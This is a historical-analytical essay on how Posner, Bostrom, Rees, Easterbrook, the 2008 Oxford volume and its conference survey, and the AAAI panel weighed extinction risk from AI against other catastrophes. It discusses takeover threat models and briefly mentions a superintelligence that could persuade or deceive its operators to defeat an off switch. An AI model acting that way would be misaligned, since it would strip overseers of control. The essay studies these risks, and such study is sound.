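The result depends heavily on Posner's guesses. The collider breaks even at an extinction risk of about 1 in 12 million a year, slightly below the figure he chose. At 1 in 500 million, the expected cost of extinction over the ten years is only about $10 million, and the collider's benefits easily exceed its costs. Parson pointed out that the collider would fail the cost-benefit test even with no extinction risk if its benefits were below about $200 million a year.

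### Working backwards from spending

When nobody knew the probability of a disaster, Posner used what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. The expected cost of a disaster is its probability multiplied by the loss, so if a government spends C each year to prevent a loss of L, C divided by L is roughly the probability on which it is acting. For example, spending $1 billion a year to prevent a loss of $100 billion implies an annual probability of 1 percent. If the real probability seems much higher, the government may be spending too little.

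Posner applied this method to asteroids, global warming and bioterrorism. The table uses his figures, with Parson's correction of an arithmetic error in the result for warming.

| Disaster | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that kills everyone | $3.9 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million |
| Asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people | $3.9 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 770 million |
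| Abrupt warming (United States only) | Just under $2 billion | $67 trillion | 1 in 39,000 |
| Biological attack that kills 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 |

The case for spending more is strongest in the second row. A British task force had estimated the yearly probability of such an impact at about 1 in 250,000, roughly 3,000 times the implied figure. The implied probability for the largest asteroids is close to the real one, since they strike every 50 to 100 million years. Posner had no independent estimate for a biological attack, but 1 in 500,000 seemed too low to him.

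Posner called the result "just a clue" because it does not show what more money would achieve. Suppose a disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, and the first $1 billion of spending reduces that to $500 million. Spending another $1 billion to remove the remaining $500 million would be wasteful.

Parson worked out how misleading the clue could be. If each 1 percent increase in spending lowers the probability of disaster by *a* percent, the best amount to spend is *a* times the expected cost that remains. Posner's comparison is therefore exact only if *a* equals 1. If *a* is 0.1, the government should spend only a tenth of that cost. If spending can't reduce the risk at all, the government should spend nothing, however terrible the disaster.

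### Disputes over the probabilities

All the Harvard physicists whom The Harvard Crimson asked about the accelerator calculation rejected it. Gary Feldman told the paper that the risk was so close to zero that risk-benefit analysis was "not helpful". But the method can account for a tiny risk by giving it a tiny cost, so Feldman's real disagreement with Posner was about the probability.

Like Rees, the physicists pointed to cosmic rays, which the Moon has survived for billions of years. According to the Crimson, Posner had anticipated this argument. He argued that a cosmic ray hitting a stationary target tends to scatter the nuclei, whereas the collider's head-on collisions might let them clump together. He also distrusted the official safety assessment because the laboratory had chosen its four authors, who stood to gain if the collider succeeded. This conflict of interest is a reason to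 want other assessors, but it does not show that the risk was higher than they said.

Parson reports that the Brookhaven team's upper limits on the risk ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion a year, depending on the team's assumptions. At Posner's price for extinction, the expected cost would range from $12 billion to $1,200 a year. Parson concluded that the calculation was useful for raising the right questions about the collider but could not answer them.

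The collider had run safely for four years when Posner wrote, but he did not think this changed the odds. He thought a disaster was so unlikely in any one year that a few safe years revealed almost nothing. By contrast, if you step on a suspected land mine and nothing happens, you learn a lot about whether it is one. Stone replied that any relevant evidence should lower the estimate at least a little.

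Stone could have added that the main uncertainty was whether dangerous strangelets could exist at all, which is a fixed fact, like whether the object is a mine. If they could exist and the collider made them easily, four years of operation would probably have shown it. Posner would be right if each collision instead carried a small, fixed chance of disaster.

Posner argued more broadly that decision-makers facing uncertainty may still know enough to rule out the worst choices. Under what he called the "tolerable windows" approach, they may be able to identify a range of spending that is neither grossly inadequate nor grossly excessive, even without a reliable probability estimate. He used this approach to argue for postponing a planned collider upgrade that would produce collisions at up to 40 times the existing rate.

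### The value of lives, present and future

Parson thought the $50,000 value for a life was the strangest part of Posner's method. Studies of how people value risk did not cover dangers this small, so they gave no evidence for lowering the value of a life. People ignore some tiny risks but exaggerate others, especially unfamiliar or dreaded ones. Posner's analogy with Russian roulette did not support the lower value either, because in standard models the value of a life varies with risk only when the risk is high, and is constant below about 1 in 1,000.

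The cut also leads to odd comparisons. Posner valued lives at $2 million each for the asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, so those deaths cost five times as much as human extinction. The deaths of 100 million Americans in a biological attack also cost more than extinction. The calculation already includes probability separately, so lowering the value of each life because a disaster is unlikely counts the low probability twice.

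Posner used the low figure to be conservative, hoping to show that a danger deserved attention even if he assigned a low value to each life. This works for the asteroid, because a higher value would only strengthen his conclusion. In the accelerator case, the result is close enough that a higher value could reverse it. Parson thought a more conventional value would raise the monetary cost of extinction by a factor of 40 to 100. If the probability of extinction is 1 in 500 million, the collider roughly breaks even at a factor of 40 and fails the cost-benefit test at a factor of 100.

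The choice of how many future people to count matters even more. Posner cited an estimate that 100 quadrillion people might live before the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. If each life were valued at $50,000, extinction would cost about eight million times as much as he assumed, and even a risk of 1 in 500 million a year would have an expected cost of $10 trillion a year. Posner replied that treating all those lives as equal would require the present generation to give up almost everything. That is a reason to give future lives less weight, but it does not explain why future generations together should count for exactly as much as the people alive now.

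Discounting can make the distant future almost irrelevant. At 5 percent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Posner addressed this by translating discount rates into time horizons. A cost of $1 a year for ever has a present value of $1 divided by the rate. At 4 percent this is $25, the same as counting 25 years in full and ignoring everything afterwards. At 1 percent it is $100, which is equivalent to counting a full century. He thought even 1 percent might be too high, because most people care whether humanity survives beyond the next hundred years. He gave the example that people today are glad the ancient Romans did not respond to the fall of their empire by wiping out humanity.

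Parson objected that Posner barely developed this idea and did not use it in his analysis. It made little difference for the accelerator, because the costs, benefits and danger all fell within the same ten years, but it would matter more for AI. The 3 percent rate Posner used for the accelerator corresponds to a horizon of about 33 years. If human-level robots were "decades" away, they might arrive just inside or just outside it.

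### The same calculation for AI

Posner gave no probability for extinction caused by AI, so the following figures are only an illustration. They use his $600 trillion price for human extinction and two assumed probabilities. In the last column, the danger begins 30 years later and the loss is discounted at 3 percent a year.

| Assumed yearly risk | Expected cost per year | Valued 30 years earlier |
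|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $60 million | $25 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $60 billion | $25 billion |

The higher risk adds up to about 1 percent per century. Delay reduces both costs by about 60 percent, but the choice of probability changes them a thousandfold. Posner's omission of AI therefore makes more sense if he thought the risk was extremely small than if he only thought it was a few decades away.

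Posner put the expected cost of an asteroid impact that kills 1.5 billion people at $12 billion a year and concluded that the world should spend more on preventing it. AI would have the same expected cost at a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000, or about 1 in 20,000 if the danger were 30 years away. Both thresholds are based on a value of $50,000 per life, which makes his omission of AI easier to defend. He valued lives at $2 million when the risk was 1 in 250,000, and at that value a 1 in 10,000 risk from AI would have an expected cost of $2.4 trillion a year.

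The lack of a reliable probability cannot explain the omission. In his 2008 chapter, Posner said that "no probability, high or low, can be assigned" to abrupt warming, but he still analysed it at length. He could also have used the inverse method. If the world had been spending $1 million a year on making AI safe, the implied yearly risk of extinction would have been 1 in 600 million. Anyone who thought the real risk was higher would have had reason to ask what more spending could do.

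A better defence is that there was little to spend money on. Astronomers knew how to find asteroids and needed more telescopes. In 2004 nobody had a comparable plan for making a superintelligent machine safe, so extra spending might have reduced the risk very little. Parson's *a* would then be close to zero, and even a large expected cost would justify only modest spending.

A high expected cost would not necessarily have justified stopping AI research either. The accelerator test compares the danger with the benefits, and intelligent machines could be worth far more than $60 billion a year. Posner partly answered this by arguing that further consumption adds little to people's welfare once they are rich, so they should be reluctant to accept a higher risk of catastrophe in order to consume more.

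His analysis of warming suggests another way to think about a distant danger. He imagined a 70 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss in 2024, which emission controls costing $500 billion could prevent. If people would learn by 2014 whether the danger was real, and could still prevent the loss then, they should wait. The expected cost of waiting is about $260 billion, after discounting at 3 percent and allowing for the 30 percent chance that no controls are needed. But suppose that spending $100 billion immediately on better technology would halve the later cost of the controls. That would save about $130 billion, so it would be worth doing even though the danger might turn out to be imaginary. (Posner's own totals are somewhat higher because he discounted incorrectly, but his conclusion is the same.)

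By this reasoning, early research on AI safety could have been worthwhile in 2004 if it made later precautions cheaper or more effective. Posner was content to wait on nanotechnology because he expected scientists to learn more before it became dangerous. Waiting makes sense only if a warning comes early enough to act on. Posner agreed with Kurzweil that a computer would "roar past" human intelligence, which is a reason to doubt that a warning about AI would come in time.

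## The 2008 Oxford volume and survey

Posner gave robots about five of the 322 pages in *Catastrophe*. He later wrote the public policy chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that devoted 38 pages to AI. Oxford University Press published the collection on 3 July 2008. Two weeks later the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Bostrom worked, held a conference on the same subject and asked participants how likely various hazards were to kill large numbers of people before 2100. Their answers are better evidence of AI's rank than the number of pages it received in the book.

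### The thirteen risk chapters

Bostrom and Cirkovic began the volume with an introduction and eight background chapters, on subjects such as human evolution, insurance and the psychology of judging risks. These fill the first 202 pages. Each of the other thirteen chapters covers one kind of risk. Page counts in the table run from the start of a chapter to the start of the next chapter or part.

| Part | Subject | Authors | Pages | Length |
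|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | Super-volcanoes | Rampino | 205–221 | 17 |
| Nature | Comets and asteroids | Napier | 222–237 | 16 |
| Nature | Exploding stars, solar flares and cosmic rays | Dar | 238–262 | 25 |
| Unintended consequences | Climate change | Frame and Allen | 265–286 | 22 |
| Unintended consequences | Plagues and pandemics | Kilbourne | 287–307 | 21 |
| Unintended consequences | Artificial intelligence | Yudkowsky | 308–345 | 38 |
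| Unintended consequences | Physics experiments | Wilczek | 346–362 | 17 |
| Unintended consequences | Social collapse | Hanson | 363–378 | 16 |
| Hostile acts | Nuclear war | Cirincione | 381–401 | 21 |
| Hostile acts | Nuclear terrorism | Ackerman and Potter | 402–449 | 48 |
| Hostile acts | Biotechnology | Nouri and Chyba | 450–480 | 31 |
| Hostile acts | Nanotechnology | Phoenix and Treder | 481–503 | 23 |
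| Hostile acts | Totalitarianism | Caplan | 504–519 | 16 |

Only the chapter on nuclear terrorism is longer than the one on AI, which takes up 12 percent of the 311 pages on particular risks. An equal division would have given it about 8 percent. Bostrom's 2002 list of extinction causes devoted only 4 percent of its words to badly programmed superintelligence, and Posner's book devoted less than 2 percent to robots. Joy's essay gave AI a larger share than the Oxford volume did, with about a fifth of its words on robots.

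The order changes if chapters on related subjects are combined. Nuclear weapons have 69 pages, disease 52 and threats from space 41, each across two chapters. AI comes fourth with 38 pages, ahead of nanotechnology with 23 and physics with 17, about ten of which cover particle accelerators.

The chapter on AI is more than twice as long as the one on comets and asteroids, although the reading list on the book's website had four times as many works on asteroids as on AI. The AI chapter is long largely because Yudkowsky wrote it. He also wrote the chapter on cognitive biases, and his two chapters come to 67 pages, more than any other contributor wrote. Another author might well have written half as much about AI.

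Most of the other authors had more evidence to work with. Cirincione could estimate deaths from the size of existing arsenals. The summary of his talk in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) puts casualties from the missiles of a single Russian submarine at 11 to 17 million, and from a war between India and Pakistan at 31 million. Kilbourne had the Black Death, cholera and smallpox to describe, and spent only about two pages on future plagues. Ackerman and Potter wrote about eleven pages on the probability of nuclear terrorism alone.

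Yudkowsky had no past AI disaster to describe. He first warned against imagining that machines would think like people, then argued that designers must learn how to give an AI safe goals before it becomes powerful. His chapter has at most three pages of references, compared with about eight in the chapter on nuclear terrorism.

The volume also gave chapters to hazards that did not seem to be much of a threat. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, summarised the physics chapter as finding no credible risk and the climate chapter as finding a global catastrophe unlikely any time soon. By contrast, in his summary of the AI chapter, AI was very difficult to assess but might eventually either destroy humanity or protect it from every other catastrophe in the book.

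### Unintended consequences and hostile acts

The editors put AI under "risks from unintended consequences" and the chapters on nuclear, biological and nanotechnological weapons under "risks from hostile acts". Posner had similarly classed robots as a scientific accident.

The heading suits Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device, because nobody would want that result. It does not suit hostile uses of AI, such as Bostrom's 2002 scenario of a small group using an obedient superintelligence to rule the world, or Drexler's scenario of a state using AI to replace and perhaps kill its citizens.

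According to Baum, the editors acknowledged that their categories were fuzzy. The conference organisers grouped the risks differently. They put the nanotechnology talk with the AI talk under unintended consequences, although Phoenix and Treder, who gave the nanotechnology talk, had also written the book's chapter on the subject. The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference abstracts list the biotechnology talk under "Nature".

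The choice of heading still matters because it suggests where to look for a remedy. Governments can try to prevent hostile acts by guarding dangerous materials and watching the people who might want them. The obvious remedy for an engineering accident is better engineering, which was also Yudkowsky's main concern. But a machine that did exactly what its owners wanted would count as well engineered, and the danger would then depend on who owned it.

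### How the editors and reviewers weighed AI

Bostrom and Cirkovic opened their introduction with eight examples of possible global catastrophes, including pandemics, worldwide tyrannies and economic collapse. AI was not one of them, unless they meant to include it under "out-of-control scientific experiments". They introduced the five chapters on unintended consequences in about five pages, so AI can have taken up only a small part of the introduction. They did not rank the risks in the opening discussion, and said that one reason to study them together was to avoid fixating on one or two dangers that had caught the imagination of experts or the public.

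The editors did give contributors one instruction that favoured AI, which was to assess each risk as it might develop over time as well as at present. No machine in 2008 was close to threatening human survival, so a book about only current dangers could have left AI out.

Rees wrote the foreword and gave AI three sentences near the end. In 2004 he had called superintelligent computers "probably science fiction", but he now advised readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction. He placed AI after climate change, the loss of species, and biological weapons made by small groups, which he expected people to confront within ten to twenty years. He mentioned AI only when he turned to a post-human era that "may be only centuries away". His tone had therefore changed slightly since 2004, while his order of concern stayed the same.

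Reviewers disagreed about the AI chapter. Peter, the blogger who had wanted more about AI from Posner, reviewed Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection in September 2008 and thought the chapter was probably its most important. He found some of the claims about how fast an AI could take over implausible, but thought the argument required only that whoever got there first would have an advantage. A 2009 review in the journal Disaster Prevention and Management listed "hostile artificial intelligence run amok" with asteroid strikes and catastrophic climate change as examples of very large and very unlikely hazards. Baum called AI and nanotechnology "exotic" and was glad that the editors had included them, because research into their risks lacked strong institutional support.

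### The conference survey

The survey asked participants for their best guess at the chance of several kinds of disaster before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answer to each question. The last column of the table shows the median for extinction divided by the median for at least a million deaths.

| Hazard | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Extinction | Extinction compared with 1 million deaths |
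|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 in 2 |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 1 in 5 |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | about 1 in 25 |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1 in 15 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 30 |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 1 in 10 |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 1,200 |
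| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 1 in 500 |
| Any cause | | | 19% | |

AI's rank in the survey depends on the severity of the outcome. Among the eight hazards, it ranks seventh for killing at least a million people, ties for fifth for killing at least a billion, and ties for first with nanotechnology weapons for causing extinction. Natural pandemics fall from second for killing at least a million people to seventh for extinction. The same answers could therefore have put AI near the bottom of a catalogue of global catastrophes and near the top of a catalogue of extinction risks.

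### From a million deaths to extinction

Any disaster that kills everyone also kills at least a million people. Dividing a respondent's estimate for extinction by her estimate for at least a million deaths therefore gives how likely she thinks it is that a disaster which kills a million will go on to kill everyone. Someone who gave the median answers would put that chance at one half for AI, one fifth for nanotechnology weapons, one fifteenth for engineered pandemics and one thirtieth for nuclear war.

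The gap between the columns for a billion deaths and for extinction gives the same imaginary respondent's estimate of the chance that a catastrophe kills at least a billion people but not everyone. She would put this at 9 percent for nuclear war and zero for superintelligent AI, since in her view a machine able to kill a billion people would also kill the rest.

Most disasters leave survivors because some people are far away, well supplied or immune. Hanson argued at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference that if people differ a lot in their ability to withstand a disaster, it may help to increase those differences, for example by building sanctuaries where a few people could survive and rebuild society. A sanctuary could protect people from a winter caused by soot or from a germ. It would be much less useful against a machine that would take the sanctuary apart for its materials.

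The survey's wording probably raised the ratio too. It covered only deaths caused by superintelligent AI, which left out accidents and attacks involving less capable machines. Such machines might kill a million people but would be unlikely to kill everyone. If the survey had covered AI of every kind, the estimate for a million deaths would probably have been higher and the estimate for extinction much the same.

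The ratios are only a rough guide, because the median respondent may differ from one column to another. Suppose three people answered the questions on AI as follows.

| Respondent | At least 1 million deaths | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 1 in 1 |
| B | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10 |
| C | 50% | 10% | 1 in 5 |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 1 in 5 |

The medians are 10 and 5 percent, as in the real survey, and dividing the second by the first gives one half. But none of the three believes the ratio is one half, and the median of their own ratios is one fifth. We can't tell from the published medians alone whether the real answers were like this. The difference between one half for AI and one thirtieth for nuclear war is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in what people believed, but the difference between one fifth for nanotechnology weapons and one tenth for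 nanotechnology accidents may not reflect one.

### Who answered, and what the survey left out

Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They did not report how many people responded or describe the respondents. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them than other experts are. Bostrom suspected something similar of people who write books on the subject.

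But the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference abstracts describe 21 talks, and only one, by Yudkowsky, was mainly about AI. Three were about threats from space and two about nuclear weapons. If the audience resembled the speakers, most respondents were not AI researchers, so they had little professional reason to exaggerate the danger of AI but also little professional knowledge of it.

Missing answers are a more serious problem. Sandberg and Bostrom left blanks out of the medians, although they recognised that some participants might have left a blank to mean zero. If five people answer 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 percent, the median is 5. If two more leave the question blank because they think the disaster is impossible, the true median of the seven is 3. Omitting blanks would most inflate the medians for hazards that some participants considered impossible. Participants could easily have thought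 that of superintelligent machines or self-copying nanomachines, but hardly anyone would have thought it of nuclear war. The two 5 percent medians at the top of the extinction column are therefore the most likely to be too high.

Some of the hazards overlap as well, since all wars include nuclear wars and would include a war fought with nanotechnology weapons. Sandberg and Bostrom also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher total probability when its parts are listed separately. This could have inflated the figures for nanotechnology, which had two questions, more than those for AI, which had one.

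The median estimates for individual extinction risks need not add up to the overall median of 19 percent. For the same reason, dividing the AI median of 5 percent by 19 percent does not show that respondents attributed about a quarter of the total risk to AI. Individual respondents may have divided up the risk very differently.

The survey did not ask about physics disasters, but respondents could write in other risks, and some named physics research, asteroids, totalitarian world government or disasters caused by climate change. The omission is surprising because two of the talks discussed the safety of high-energy experiments. In one of them, Hillerbrand, Ord and Sandberg used risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider to show that a very low probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. If a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand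 chance that the calculation contains a mistake, the possible mistake matters far more than the calculated risk. The survey does not show where participants would have ranked physics disasters, or any other write-in, relative to AI.

The question about AI was also narrow in scope. According to a comment in the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a later survey, the 2008 participants estimated only the chance that superintelligent AI would cause extinction by 2100. They were not asked about later disasters or ones that left people alive in a permanently stunted world. Bostrom had given such outcomes "substantial probability" in 2002, and most of his examples involved AI or uploaded minds. A survey of existential risk as he defined it might well have put AI alone in first place.

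### First place for extinction

With these reservations, AI already tied for first place as a cause of extinction among respondents in 2008. All wars together came just behind, at 4 percent, but a one-point gap in an informal survey means little. AI's lead over engineered pandemics and nuclear war is clearer.

The survey result differs less from Bostrom's 2002 ranking than AI's move from fourth place to joint first suggests. In both, deliberate misuse of nanotechnology was at the top and AI was above engineered pathogens. The survey had no question about the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, which was third in 2002. The main change was in nuclear war, which Bostrom had ranked second. Its median estimate in the survey was a fifth of AI's. Even that may not show a shift in opinion, because the survey covered only the period to 2100 and had a different group of respondents.

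Respondents also suggested what policymakers should do, and support for action on AI was much weaker than its rank would suggest. Sandberg and Bostrom found strong interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology, but mixed views on AI, nanotechnology and the enhancement of human thinking. Some respondents wanted governments to avoid funding these technologies, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would control them, understand the risks and use them against other dangers. The advice on nuclear weapons was much more definite, with several respondents calling for disarmament, or at least for arsenals too small to threaten human survival.

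## Reasons given for treating artificial intelligence as remote or minor

Superintelligent AI tied for first place as a cause of extinction in the 2008 survey, but several writers had passed over it in the years before, and a panel of leading AI researchers played it down a year later. Some of them gave reasons. Readers have had to guess at others, because authors rarely explain why they leave a hazard out. A writer might have worried less about AI because a disaster seemed unlikely, because it was not urgent, or because nobody could yet do much to prevent it. The first reason justifies ranking the risk low, while the other two justify only a low priority.

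### Machines that were decades away

Posner had two reasons for moving on quickly from artificial intelligence. One was that superintelligent machines would need decades of scientific progress. According to Stone, he also wrote that the problem in building a computer as capable as the human brain was "not the hardware but software". Rees had also thought such machines remote, as had Brown and Duguid.

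In 2004 it was fair to say that a necessary discovery was still missing, and Joy's critics had made the same point about software. But that made the date uncertain, not necessarily late, since the discovery might come in five years or in a hundred. If it came late, the program would run on computers much faster than it needed, and people might have little warning of the danger.

"Decades" was also not very distant by Posner's own standards. He analysed abrupt global warming in detail, although Parson thought a corrected calculation should place that disaster a few decades away too. Posner could have replied that emissions build up and are hard to undo, so controls have to start early, while a machine that nobody has built does no harm. That would be a reason to treat warming as more urgent, but not to think the machine would be any safer once it existed.

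A hazard's remoteness lowers its estimated likelihood only if the estimate covers a fixed period. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that superintelligence arrives by 2100, and a 10 percent chance that it kills everyone once it exists. Her estimate for extinction by 2100 is 5 percent, the same as the survey's median. If she cuts the chance of arrival by 2100 to 10 percent, the estimate falls to 1 percent. But if she is sure that superintelligence will eventually be built, her estimate with no time limit stays at 10 percent. Rees was writing about a single century, so the remoteness of AI gave him a better reason to rank it low than it would have given Bostrom, whose list of extinction causes had no end date.

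Failed forecasts made it easier to believe that artificial intelligence was remote. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and none had appeared. Posner wrote, "After enough false prophecies of doom, people stop paying attention." Stone gives Posner's example, the astronomer Carl Sagan's 1991 warning that oil fires in the Gulf War could ruin harvests as a volcanic eruption had in 1816. Past failures are a good reason to distrust the next forecast that names a near date, but they are much weaker evidence about what will happen over the rest of the century.

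### Reasons that readers have to supply

Posner does not seem to have said that he left robots out of his worked examples because nobody could put a number on the risk, and he analysed abrupt warming and bioterrorism without reliable probabilities. Bailey, reviewing the book for Reason, thought the lack of reliable probabilities weakened Posner's case for spending more against bioterrorism. He counted more kinds of spending as protection than Posner did, and guessed that the total implied a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, far above Posner's 1 in 500,000.

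In *Thinking about the indeterminate* (Issues in Science and Technology), Fischhoff made a similar point about all the disasters in Posner's book. He wrote that scientists could identify the processes that might combine to cause each one, but did not know enough about their strength and interactions to say how likely it was. If that were a reason to dismiss AI, it would also be a reason to dismiss much of the rest of the book. Not knowing how likely a disaster is also doesn't justify ranking it low, since its probability may not be low.

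Posner thought that anyone assessing threats should set a cutoff and ignore threats below it, because they would take up more attention than they were worth. He applied this rule to comets, because for every 100 asteroids that come close enough to endanger the Earth, only about one comet does. He may have thought that AI also fell below the cutoff, but this is a guess. Stone cited astronomers who believed that many comets were too dark for existing searches to find. If they were right, Posner dismissed comets partly because those searches had missed them. Someone could make the same mistake about an AI that has not been built yet.

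People could also feel safe because they expected to be able to switch off a dangerous machine or confine it. Bostrom's list applies confinement to nanotechnology, which helps explain why he ranked grey goo below deliberate misuse, but it mentions no such safeguard for superintelligence. Drexler had come closer to relying on confinement for AI when he proposed that machines check one another. An off switch was enough for every computer of the time, but people disputed whether it would be enough for a machine that could persuade or deceive its operators. Good had explained in 1970 why it might not be.

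Posner thought that a robot could be destructive without being conscious. If so, doubts about machine consciousness, like those Joy heard from Searle, would not rule out the danger.

Park gave a more direct reason in his review of Rees for Issues in Science and Technology. He wrote that new threats, including superintelligent computers, were difficult to treat "because they don't yet exist and may never do so". This was sound as a point about tractability, because nobody in 2003 could test a safeguard on a superintelligent machine, although people could work on the theory. Park went further with grey goo, putting the risk at zero. He argued that bacteria already turn their surroundings into copies of themselves and stop when the local food runs out. He offered no comparable argument about intelligent machines. Posner's comparison of humans with chimpanzees is the nearest one from nature,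 and it is much less reassuring.

### Easterbrook's guide to doomsday

In July 2003, three years after publishing Joy's essay, Wired printed an attack on the whole genre. In *We're All Gonna Die!*, Easterbrook (2003) ranked ten supposed dooms from least to most threatening: a statistical forecast of humanity's lifespan, chemical weapons, germ warfare, accelerator accidents, nanobots, black holes, a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and asteroids. He had already set nuclear war apart as a danger that really might extinguish humanity.

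Easterbrook's list did not include intelligent machines, although he named both Joy and Rees among the serious people who were worried. He came closest when he remarked that people and machines might converge in ways his readers would find ghastly, but that this would probably be "an adaptation". He was judging whether that result would be bad, and he neither discussed nor argued against the possibility that machines would kill people.

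Easterbrook's arguments against other predicted catastrophes can still be tested on AI. He appealed most often to the historical record. Weaponised smallpox escaped from a Soviet laboratory in 1971 and killed three people, and anthrax escaped from another in 1979 and killed 68. Neither accident started an epidemic, and even the Black Death left most people alive. This is good evidence about germs like those, though Easterbrook allowed that genetic engineering might produce worse ones. The argument does not carry over to AI. About half a century of AI research had passed without a catastrophe, but no program written in that time could have caused one by outthinking people, so the record doesn't show how safe a more capable program would be.

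Easterbrook also appealed to physical limits. He quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had calculated that a nanobot could fly or swim no faster than a tenth of an inch per second, "barely fast enough to chase a snail". An equivalent argument about AI would have to show that machines could not become much more intelligent than people, or that intelligence would not give them much power. Easterbrook did not argue for either point, though both would bear directly on the likelihood of the risk.

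Easterbrook's most convincing argument, which followed John Maddox, a former editor of Nature, was that improbable threats distract governments from confirmed ones. He wrote that President Clinton should have worried about al-Qaeda instead of a novel in which a supergerm kills most of New York, and he pointed out that 41 million Americans had no health insurance. But he still thought that NASA should perhaps study how to stop an asteroid, because an impact would be terminal and people might be able to prevent it. They could do nothing about the magnetic poles. By that standard, AI deserved attention if early research could help, even if disaster was unlikely, and the research would have cost very little compared with insuring 41 million people.

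### What 2001 did for biology

The science writer Corey Powell observed in Discover in 2010 that doomsday fears follow fashion. People feared nuclear war in the 1980s, asteroids in the 1990s, and biological weapons after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed.

Some, including Joy, had turned their attention to biological threats earlier that year because of the Australian mousepox experiment. The modified virus did not infect humans, but Bostrom reported a suspicion that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. By Easterbrook's figure, about two-thirds of people who catch natural smallpox survive, so a modified strain could kill a much larger share. The modified mousepox also killed vaccinated mice, which suggested that a stockpile of smallpox vaccine might not be enough.

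The September 11 attacks showed that a small group was willing to kill thousands of strangers, but the attackers used airliners, so the attacks revealed nothing new about germs. The anthrax letters, which killed five people, showed that somebody with access to a dangerous microbe would use it. Because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, the letters could not have started a pandemic. Together, the events of 2001 were strong evidence that more biological attacks would come and weaker evidence that one of them could end humanity.

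The September 2001 attacks gave authors a reason to rank engineered pathogens higher, so AI could fall in a list without anyone having decided that it was safer. The attacks were not evidence about badly programmed machines, which could do harm without terrorists. Rees made his bet about a biological disaster in 2002, and Posner chose bioterrorism as one of his four main cases. Bostrom seems to have been less affected. He revised his paper after the attacks, and the published version still ranked engineered pathogens one place below superintelligence.

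Biological risks were also more tractable, because vaccines and monitoring would help against natural diseases too. In 2001 no comparable measures were available against a superintelligence.

### Good-story bias

Rees had associated superintelligent computers with science fiction, and robots appear in many films, so AI is a natural test for what Bostrom called good-story bias, the tendency to find dramatic endings plausible because fiction has made them familiar. Bostrom suggested that films seldom show humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and without another civilisation replacing it, because this would not be much fun to watch. He thought it might still be much more probable than human heroes repelling an invasion of robot warriors.

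His remedy was to believe dramatic scenarios a little less and dull ones a little more. Applied to AI, this makes a long war between people and robots less credible, which fits Bostrom's view that robots of roughly human intelligence were extremely unlikely to exterminate humanity. It also makes it more credible that a machine would take the solar system apart to finish a calculation, because that scenario has no battle and leaves no time for heroism.

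Suppose someone estimates a 3 percent chance of extinction in a robot war and a 1 percent chance of sudden extinction caused by a machine with the wrong goal. If films have tripled the first estimate and halved the second, the corrected figures are 1 and 2 percent. The total risk from AI falls from 4 percent to 3, but most of it now comes from the machine with the wrong goal. Under some other assumptions, the total would rise. Nobody had measured the bias from films, so nobody could tell from it whether AI as a whole belonged higher or lower on a list of risks.

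Bostrom's example of the calculating machine is also a little less dull than it looks, because it resembles very old stories about wishes that go wrong. The machine grants a request too literally and kills the person who made the request. Anyone who applies Bostrom's correction strictly should discount this example slightly too.

Posner blamed fiction for a different error. According to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), he thought science fiction lulls people because its catastrophes so often fail to happen. The two ideas are compatible, because a film can make a robot attack seem likely and a human defeat seem unlikely.

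The objection that dangerous AI belongs in science fiction is fair when applied to the scenarios in films, but it does not show that AI in general is safe. *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a later article in Scientific American, calls Hollywood's armies of evil robots "just silly" and identifies the real problem as machines that become very good at achieving something other than what people want.

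### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The most authoritative case for calm came from AI researchers. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the chairs. Among them were Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso, who had challenged Joy in 2001. None of the members had written any of the catalogues. But the panel did include Oren Etzioni, who wrote a 1994 paper with Daniel Weld that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) counts among the early works on the dangers of AI.

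The members split into three groups. One considered the pace of progress and the loss of control, another shorter-term problems, and the third ethics and law. After months of discussion by email and telephone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genetic material. The chairs chose the place partly for that association, but they stressed that the biologists had faced an urgent problem and had recently paused some of their research. AI, by contrast, had made steady progress, at a pace its own researchers called somewhat disappointing.

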